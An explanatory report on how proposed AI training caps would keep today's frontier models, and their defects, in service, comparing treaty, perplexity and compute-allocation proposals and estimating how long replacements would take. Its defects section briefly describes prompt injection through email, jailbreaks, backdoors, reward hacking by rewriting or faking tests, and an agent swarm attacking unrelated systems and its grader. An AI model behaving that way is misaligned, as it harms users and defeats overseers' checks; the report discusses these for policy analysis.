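# Long-term dependence on existing frontier AI models under a training cap

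## How a training cap could fix the set of AI models in use

A training cap is a legal or agreed limit on the training of new AI models. Most proposals set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps computers perform during training. Others set it by how well the trained model does on a standard measure. Supporters want a cap because they expect developers to build systems nobody can control before anyone knows how to make them safe.

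Proposed caps usually exempt models trained before the limit takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Society would then rely for years on a more or less fixed set of models, and the faults in those models might persist too.

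### From training run to finished model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an automated process measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of data.

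The first and usually broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Engineers track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

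Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. Developers may show the model examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score (reinforcement learning). Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Much of what users take for a model's character comes from post-training.

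After training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. Running the model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, reads the weights without changing them, no matter how many requests the model handles.

A common rule of thumb gives the compute that training takes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. About two of the six operations are used to make the prediction, and about four to calculate how each weight should change. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

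Running that model takes only the two operations for prediction. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as 30 billion such answers.

### Why a cap reaches new training and not use

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, which explains much of how the proposed caps are designed. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips working together, which inspectors may be able to find. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy quickly and run on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

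OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025 for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in their proposed treaty, so no one could lawfully train it again. But the model runs on a single data-centre chip, and the treaty would let people keep up to 16 top-end chips outside monitored buildings. No one could recall the model either, because nobody knows how many copies are on private machines.

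The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and can switch the service off, so a government could in principle order it to do so. Most proposals for a cap don't ask for that. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would need more invasive measures, and their design assumes that the cap takes effect before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They write that if such a model already existed, governments would have to control use as well as training.

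A cap that restricted training but not use would also let companies keep earning revenue. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would stop frontier training by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving existing models to outside customers. Such a cap might well increase the use of old models, since chips previously used to train their successors would now run them.

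### What could be wrong with the models that remain

Four kinds of defect matter here, and they don't all call for the same repair.

A model's values are the priorities it applies when a question calls for judgement. For example, a chatbot asked whether to move an ageing parent into a care home might consistently put the asker's career and freedom ahead of family duty. Many people would disagree about whether that ordering is right. It is a public matter because everyone who asks the model gets the same leaning.

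A bias is a systematic tilt that the facts do not support. For example, a model that screens job applications may score a CV lower when only the name changes.

Security flaws let an outsider make a model do what its developer or user has forbidden. For example, an assistant that reads someone's email might obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message, and forward private files. Scher and colleagues point out that it is still relatively easy to write jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce outputs its developer tries to prevent. A worse possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that only a particular trigger activates.

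An alignment defect is a tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that the developers did not intend. For example, a coding assistant asked to get a failing test to pass might rewrite the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a high score without doing the work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a larger case, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears a more capable swarm with the same defect.

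### The argument in steps

The case for expecting these defects to last under a cap goes like this:

1. When the cap takes effect, the strongest models already exist, and developers trained them with more compute than the cap now allows.
2. New models trained under the cap are weaker.
3. People and companies therefore keep using the old ones.
4. The old models' defects stay in service with them, for as long as the cap lasts.

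Whether a training cap would fix the set of models in use depends heavily on where the cap is set. The treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the training compute of models already in wide use in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴, so the argument that new models must be weaker than existing ones would apply to some extent from the first day. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would instead agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Under that rule, new models would not have to be weaker, because a developer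 could still pretrain one as good as today's best.

Under a low cap the argument is harder to escape, but there are three ways to try.

Replacement, meaning a new model trained from scratch to take over an old one's work, would invalidate the claim that capped models are weaker. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. If that continued, models trained under a fixed cap would eventually catch up with the old ones. Designers of caps anticipate this and want to prevent it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that expert panels revise the thresholds as efficiency rises. If regulators kept a cap tight in these ways, new models could remain weaker than the old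 ones indefinitely. Replacement might still work for jobs that don't need the strongest model, and there the third step fails because users have no reason to stay with the old one.

Further training would remove the defect while keeping the old model in service, so the last step of the argument would fail. Whether companies could do this training depends on how the rule is worded. If they must use every chip-hour to serve outside customers, they have none left for repair. If the cap limits only pretraining, they can post-train as much as they like. But post-training also makes models more capable, and Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A regulator who agreed with them would be unlikely to leave post-training unlimited, and would therefore need some way to allow repairs.

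Developers can also contain a model's defect with safeguards outside the weights. They can filter requests and answers, add standing instructions to the start of every conversation, or limit what an agent can access. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, so what users could get from the model depended on which form they had. Such safeguards work only if someone controls access to the model, because a person who has downloaded open weights can run them without any filter.

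*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument. It argues that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so safety depends on a feedback loop of noticing misbehaviour, choosing a correction and applying it. A pause, on this view, would break the loop by confining alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. The essay is concerned more with research on stronger systems than with users who have to live with the faults of present ones.

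Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, researchers could still notice problems in existing models under a cap. (Amodei's own plan would not halt training.) But users benefit from a correction only if someone is allowed to apply it to the model they are using, and a badly drawn cap would hinder that.

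### Repair by succession

This problem is sharper for AI models than for ordinary software. A company that finds a fault in its word processor can change the faulty lines of code and send out a patch, even if the law forbids writing new word processors. AI developers have no such lines to change. Scher and colleagues stress that the inner workings of a model's weights remain effectively opaque and that no one can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers change the weights through training, and they commonly release the result as a new model. Safety improvements therefore reach customers largely through new releases. Anthropic says in its public retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, that it retires older models "as safer and more capable models launch".

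Anthropic released eight versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and September 2026, about one every ten weeks. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, less than thirteen months after launch. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, and Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months.

OpenAI has kept a similar pace. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A year later, only seven weeks separated GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a tracker of product support dates. Developers are due to lose access to the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release, according to an OpenAI table quoted in the developer-forum thread *Clarification needed*. OpenAI warns customers that software relying on its models may need occasional updates to keep working.

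A new model version may fix some faults, but it can also inherit others and add new ones. OpenAI found that its models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and traced it to rewards it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The habit began with GPT-5.1 and became noticeable in tests of GPT-5.5. Developers usually don't disclose whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run or from more post-training of an older base model. The difference matters because a cap on pretraining alone would still allow new versions of an old base.

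A cap would also remove one reason for retiring old models. Anthropic says it currently retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models publicly available. With few new releases to make room for, a developer could keep a model in service far longer than is usual today. Claude models are often retired after little more than a year. A limit of a few months, like the one Larsen and colleagues consider, would fit within a single model's normal time in service, but the halt Scher and colleagues envision could last decades.

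## What proposed caps allow for existing models

Whether an old model's faults outlast a cap depends first on what the cap lets people do with that model. It might let them keep running the model, train it further, or build a new one that is just as good, and it might require permission for any of these. Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a legal text, while other proposals for slowing AI are essays and blog posts that leave more details open.

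### Running the old models

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Answering a user's request does not optimise the model's parameters, so every model that exists when the treaty takes effect stays legal to run, including models a company has finished but never released.

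The paper estimates that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Existing models are exempt based on when they were trained, regardless of their size. A treaty agreed in late 2026 would therefore also exempt every model developers have trained since mid-2025, including much stronger ones.

Companies could keep their data centres, but running a large model would come with conditions. Within 120 days, owners would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and open it to monitoring. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Countries outside the treaty could not own or operate any chips that could produce superintelligence if left unsupervised.

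Scher and colleagues left the old models in use partly because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Governments can still stop people from making large changes to those copies, since that takes many chips. Scher and colleagues also wanted to keep the benefits of present-day AI, and they describe their fairly permissive design as an attempt to balance costs and benefits.

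The arms treaties cited as precedents for the proposed AI treaty reduced existing stocks of weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The AI treaty would instead leave existing large models in place, along with their defects.

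### Further training counts as post-training

The treaty limits each post-training run, including one meant to repair an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for a new model. It counts any training of a model created before the treaty as post-training, so a developer can't train an old model on another few trillion tokens of general text under the higher limit by calling it continued pretraining.

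The treaty sets a lower limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. If the general limit applied to both, a developer could start from the weights of gpt-oss-120B and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used in its original training. The resulting model could be well beyond anything the treaty lets people build from scratch. Under the lower limit, a developer can add 10²³ FLOP in one run, which is 2% of the original training compute for gpt-oss-120B and 0.1% for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

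The allowance isn't tiny in absolute terms, since 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 billion tokens. Whether that much training can fix a defect in an existing model depends on the defect.

Under the rule, a further training run on an old model that took 10²² FLOP to train may use at most 10²³ FLOP, but a new model may use 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty therefore favours replacing small models rather than training them further. It favours further training for the largest models, because a developer could match them with a new model only by getting the same capability out of far less compute.

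Scher and colleagues also anticipated some ways developers might undercount training compute. AI chips run faster at lower numerical precision, and a developer might want to count each low-precision operation as only a fraction of an operation. The treaty counts either the half-precision equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. It also counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training. Both use much of their compute to generate attempts before any weights change, and the definitions don't specify whether that compute counts toward the limit. If it does, a limit of 10²³ FLOP allows much less of this kind of training.

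Changes that don't alter the weights face no such limit. The proposed treaty excludes prompting, for example, from the training methods it regulates, so a company could keep rewriting a model's standing instructions for as long as the treaty lasted. It could also put a filter in front of the model. But many filters are themselves small AI models, and training one would count as a separate training run.

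### One repair or many

A model that stays in service for twenty years will probably need more than one repair, so it matters whether the limit applies to each run or to all runs combined. The article on training prohibits "any post-training run exceeding" the limit. Neither that article nor the definitions contain a rule for adding successive runs together. Read literally, the treaty lets a developer use 9 × 10²² FLOP on a model in January and the same amount again in March.

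Because the limit is not cumulative, developers can keep repairing their models. Under a cumulative limit of 10²³ FLOP, a developer who used 10²² FLOP on each fix would run out after ten fixes. At one fix per quarter, the developer could no longer legally repair the model after two and a half years, under a treaty that might last decades. Developers would presumably save the allowance for emergencies and leave smaller biases uncorrected.

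A per-run limit on post-training doesn't limit total training very much. Ten runs just under 10²³ FLOP add up to nearly 10²⁴, and runs below 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, don't need approval. The paper estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with such a cluster could train an existing model in weekly runs for two years and use nearly ten times the post-training limit without needing approval for any run.

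A regulator could argue, with some justification, that planned weekly slices of training are a single training run. The treaty's definition of a training run already includes iterative self-play, curriculum training and large searches over training settings, each of which is a long series of steps. Governments could also amend the treaty to count training cumulatively. Unless the amendment exempted genuine repairs, they would then use up the allowance as fast as upgrades disguised as repairs.

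### Who approves a repair

Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A developer who plans a larger run must first report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The agency can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour.

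The procedure for declared runs is burdensome for a repair. Suppose an American company finds that attackers can get its model to leak private files, and collects thousands of successful attacks to train against. To use them in a large run, it would have to give the agency's staff access to the attacks before the fix was in place, and the agency shares information about declared runs with both governments. Under the treaty, the developer supervises and logs access to the data, and inspectors can't take storage devices away, but they could still remember how an attack worked. The article on training also sets no deadline for a decision. A company in a hurry would therefore have good reason to keep its repair under 10²² FLOP, even if a larger run would work better.

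Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the agency maintains. Someone who invented a better way to remove a backdoor would need to get it whitelisted before anyone could use it at that scale. Inspectors would also look for novel methods in these runs, because Scher and colleagues regard such methods as evidence of prohibited research. Inspectors might therefore mistake a researcher with a new repair technique for one who had broken the treaty.

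The agency can authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP if it is supervised, and smaller runs may get a presumption of approval. Correcting existing models is not among the named examples, but it could probably qualify as one of the other activities if the Director-General agreed and neither the United States nor China used its veto.

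The Director-General can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days, when inaction would pose a security risk. This power is probably meant for lowering the thresholds, but the clause as written would also allow a temporary increase so that a developer could fix a dangerous flaw.

### A limit on pretraining loss

The limit that Pachocki proposed in November 2026 leaves much more room for repair, because it rests mainly on a quantity that most repairs don't touch. That quantity is pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity:

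log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

OpenAI has published scores for 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the scores have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

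Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models reach a score of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him calling for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Under his proposal, developers could cross the first limit after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and further limits would follow. He doesn't give a number for the first limit in the quoted passage, so the 0.68–0.7 range only hints at where it might be set.

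OpenAI measures the base model, before any post-training, so later repairs to an existing model would not change its score, however much compute they used.

A cap on base-model perplexity would leave developers a great deal of freedom to improve existing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's perplexity graph, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If developers can get from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 at roughly the same perplexity, they have plenty of room to correct a bias. The same freedom makes the cap less effective at slowing progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight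 models at a fixed base-model perplexity still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

Developers could also legally replace an existing model. A developer who discovered that poisoned data had planted a backdoor could clean the data and pretrain a new model from scratch, provided that it predicted no better than the limit allowed. Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, nobody could rerun the training of a model above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exemption.

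A developer might want to continue pretraining an old model on several years of recent text to update its knowledge. This can improve the model's predictions, so a model already at the limit might cross it. Whether it does depends partly on the test text. If the test uses a sample of OpenAI's code, training on world news might hardly change the score, while training on material about new programming tools could change it more.

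Pachocki wants an industry standard that developers commit to, so a company wouldn't need a regulator's permission to repair a model. But his phrase "other measurements" could cover post-training compute or scores in capability tests, and a limit on either would also reduce developers' freedom to make repairs.

### Limits on speed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation to slow it down. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems.

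As a first step, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei wants a legal restriction that would last 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

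A waiting period of this kind hardly affects models already in service. Customers can keep using them, and engineers can keep retraining them. At most, if regulators counted repair as improving AI, engineers would have to wait a few weeks or months before using the newest model to repair older ones.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. The delay may keep the present base model in use somewhat longer. Many such delays in a row would be needed to produce the kind of dependence that a low FLOP cap could produce at once.

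### Limits on how companies divide their compute

The AI Futures Project proposes restricting how companies divide their chips among different kinds of work. Whether a repair to an existing model is allowed would then depend on how auditors classify it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing, disclose how they divide it and let an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move compute away from work that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for running models for customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

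Under the proposed caps, compute counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also makes the model safer. This includes compute for generating and filtering data to make models more capable, and for customer conversations that later feed into training. Many repairs to a model's weights would probably count too. For example, training a coding assistant to stop faking its test results also makes it a better programmer. The developer could still do this training, but it would use up compute budgeted for the next model, and a company in a race will be tempted to put the next model first.

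The plan is less strict about safeguards outside the weights. The cap doesn't cover the classifiers that detect misuse, and their share rises from 4% to 11% in the example. This gives companies a reason to contain a defect instead of removing it from the weights.

The same repair might be easier to carry out under an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute, say, to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, rather than try to tell safety work from capabilities work. A repair that also improved the model could then count as safety work. But the main output of a repair is a new set of weights, which the developer of a closed model won't want to publish. Unless the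 exceptions covered weights, the repair would have to fit into the remaining 5%.

The project's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. In principle, developers could still make repairs that add no capability, but not if regulators enforced the pause by reserving every chip-hour for outside customers.

Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Customers would notice no change, but the labs would depend on older models for AI research, including research into how to repair models. The project thinks the delay would improve safety by postponing the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

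The project considers the ideal option to be a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors deciding whether each company is under it. This would reward some repairs, because a company that fixed a dangerous alignment defect would lower its assessed risk and gain room for other work. It would not reward fixing a model that gives job applicants' CVs lower scores because of their names, since that bias has no bearing on human extinction.

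Larsen and Dean regard compute reallocation as a stopgap. They would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A for international pacing or MIRI's proposed international agreement. A company might therefore have to repair the same model under one set of rules in 2027 and a much stricter set in 2028.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | May people run existing models? | May developers train them further? | May developers build equals? | Who approves? |
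|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: FLOP limits | Yes; large clusters under monitoring | Up to 10²³ FLOP per run | Only within 10²⁴ FLOP, unless exempt | US and Chinese inspectors, above 10²² FLOP |
| Pachocki: limit based on pretraining loss | Yes | Yes, unless "other measurements" restrict it | Yes, up to the limit | Nobody; developers commit to a standard |
| Amodei: waiting period for AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, for a repair |
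| AI Futures Project: all compute to customers | Yes | No | No | Government sets the rule |
| AI Futures Project: 70% customers, 25% published safety work | Yes | Yes, if published or within the other 5% | Yes, within the same shares | Auditors check the shares |
| Larsen and Dean: cap on capabilities compute | Yes | Yes, but mostly within the cap | Yes, within the cap | Auditors check the categories |

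All of these proposals allow existing models to keep running. Whether anyone may correct those models depends on what the rule measures and how it counts further training. For example, a correction using 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a single run would be illegal under the MIRI treaty without an exemption. The same correction would leave Pachocki's perplexity score unchanged, and under Larsen and Dean's plan it would probably use up part of a company's research budget.

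## Replacing old models with new ones trained under the cap

If a rule forbids the repair an old model needs, its developer can still try to train a replacement from scratch within the limit and move users to it. Under the MIRI treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a replacement for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could use at most a hundredth of the compute, so the developer would need better training methods to make up the difference.

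### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, rises by a factor g every year. A developer who once needed C_old FLOP to train the old model would need C_old / g a year later to train an equally capable one, and C_old / gᵗ after t years. The replacement becomes legal when that figure falls to the cap, C_cap. Setting C_old / gᵗ equal to C_cap and solving for t gives:

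t = ln(C_old / C_cap) / ln(g)

An old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used 100 times the compute allowed under a cap of 10²⁴. If efficiency triples each year, new models trained under the cap will match it in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they will take about 2.6 years. If methods stop improving, they will never catch up.

The table gives the wait in years under a 10²⁴ cap for three sizes of old model. The smallest is about the size of gpt-oss-120B.

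| Yearly gain (g) | Old model: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Old model: 10²⁶ FLOP | Old model: 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 1.2 | 8.8 | 25 | 38 |
| 2.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The wait for a replacement depends much more on the pace of research than on the old model's training compute. If research brings threefold gains each year, a tenfold increase in the old model's training compute adds about two years to the wait. Slowing the gains from threefold to 1.2-fold a year adds 21 years.

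The time is counted from when the developer trained the old model, which may be well before the cap takes effect. If the model was already a year old by then, the remaining wait for a replacement would be a year shorter. However, the formula only gives the time needed to match the model as it originally was. Developers may keep post-training the old model, and users will compare the replacement with the improved version.

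### How fast training gets cheaper

In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors used data on hundreds of language models to make the best-known historical estimate of g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from that estimate, which it gives as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. This is close to the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues cite.

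A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with a bigger training run, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of several sizes built with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

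The size of the gain is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. With that range, the formula gives a wait of anywhere from 14 months to forever for the 10²⁶ model. The central estimate is still the most useful guide, but it is too imprecise for a treaty to depend on its exact value.

The same data allow a rough check on how fast capped models would improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods would add about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. At 0.3 points a year, it would take three and a half years to get from GPT-4's score (1.60) to GPT-5's (2.65). OpenAI did it in under two and a half years, with compute growing.

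Anthropic has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports on Kaplan's essay. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that this total covers post-training as well as pretraining, and that many of the models used considerably less.

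Outsiders tended to overestimate the compute used to train the old models, so replacing them under the cap should take less time than those guesses implied. If training efficiency triples each year, the wait is one year shorter for every factor of three by which the old model's compute is lower. Replacing a Claude model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

The strongest models may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" may not include the Mythos and Fable models, and guesses that Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would need 5.2 years to match it if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or 3.2 years if it improved sixfold.

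Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects efficiency to rise faster as AI systems take over more of the research into training methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The wait would then be shorter than a constant g implies. But McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its rivals, and laboratories keep their methods secret. A developer without those methods would have to rediscover them before the wait given by the formula began.

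### Whether the gains hold in smaller runs

The formula is correct only if an improvement that saves compute in a large run saves the same proportion in a small one. Ho and colleagues assume this because they lack the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption, and it failed for the most important improvements of the past decade.

The researchers removed modern refinements from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to see how much each had contributed. Most contributed less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together gave a gain of about 7.9-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

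The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain since 2012 of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and the discovery that developers should train on more data relative to the size of the model. Both changes help more in bigger training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold.

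At gains of 2.1-fold a year, the wait for the 10²⁶ model grows from 4.2 years to 6.2. It could be longer still, because those gains came while the compute used for notable models was rising about fourfold a year, and a cap would stop that rise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulatory limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers confined to small runs may miss methods whose benefits appear only in large ones.

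It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a 10²⁴ cap. A run of that size is small compared with frontier runs, but it is nearly 80 times larger than the 2023 budgets in the study, so a developer working at the limit would keep the large gains that transformers have already brought. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and covered nothing invented after 2023, so they are better evidence that scale can matter than of how much it matters between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

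Some improvements would help a capped developer more than they help a frontier laboratory. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on its model of the same name, warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that scale inflates companies' own estimates of g only slightly. In his example, with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. It finds a gain of about threefold if it compares the new model's compute with what the old methods would have needed to match it, but 2.5-fold if it first shrinks the new run to the old size. Davidson expects the real difference to be small because companies probably compare methods every few months, when compute has grown little.

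Using 2.5 instead of 3 in the formula lengthens the wait from 4.2 years to five, which is inconvenient but manageable. But Davidson considers what happens when frontier compute stops growing, while a developer under the MIRI cap would have to work with a hundredth of the old model's compute, so the adjustment could well be bigger.

New models could make up some of the shortfall by reasoning for longer when they are used. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models take more compute to run. The proposed caps don't limit the compute used to run models. Longer reasoning helps a new model overtake one from before the shift, but it helps much less against the models of 2026, which already reason at length.

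### Why the MIRI treaty would stop replacements from catching up

So far, researchers have been free to look for better methods. The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would take away much of that freedom by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. It would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

A FLOP limit alone would still let AI become more capable through better algorithms and software. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could replace a 10²⁶ model without exceeding a 10²⁴ FLOP cap after 4.2 years, but so could anyone else who wanted to build its equal. After another 4.2 years, 10²⁴ FLOP would do what takes 10²⁸ with today's methods. A FLOP limit alone therefore could not sustain a halt meant to last for decades. Scher and colleagues already expect the limit to permit more capable models on the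 day it takes effect than it would have permitted when they wrote.

Training methods that need less compute also make cheating easier. If a lawful laboratory found a way to match a frontier model using 10²⁴ FLOP and the method leaked, someone could train a comparable model in about two years on the 16 H100 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored. backslashN takes Anthropic's disclosure as a sign that this problem is close or has already arrived.

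Replacements for old models are very hard to get without also making more dangerous models possible. A method that cuts the compute needed to reproduce an old model by a factor of 100 will probably also cut the compute needed to build a better one. The people who wrote the treaty would see a steady supply of new models as good as the old ones as evidence that it had stopped working.

In practice g would probably not fall to 1, because some useful research would remain legal and some illegal research would go undetected. If this research produced gains of 20% a year, a replacement for the 10²⁶ model would take 25 years. The first replacements might also get a head start from methods discovered between the old model's training and the ban, if the agency whitelisted them.

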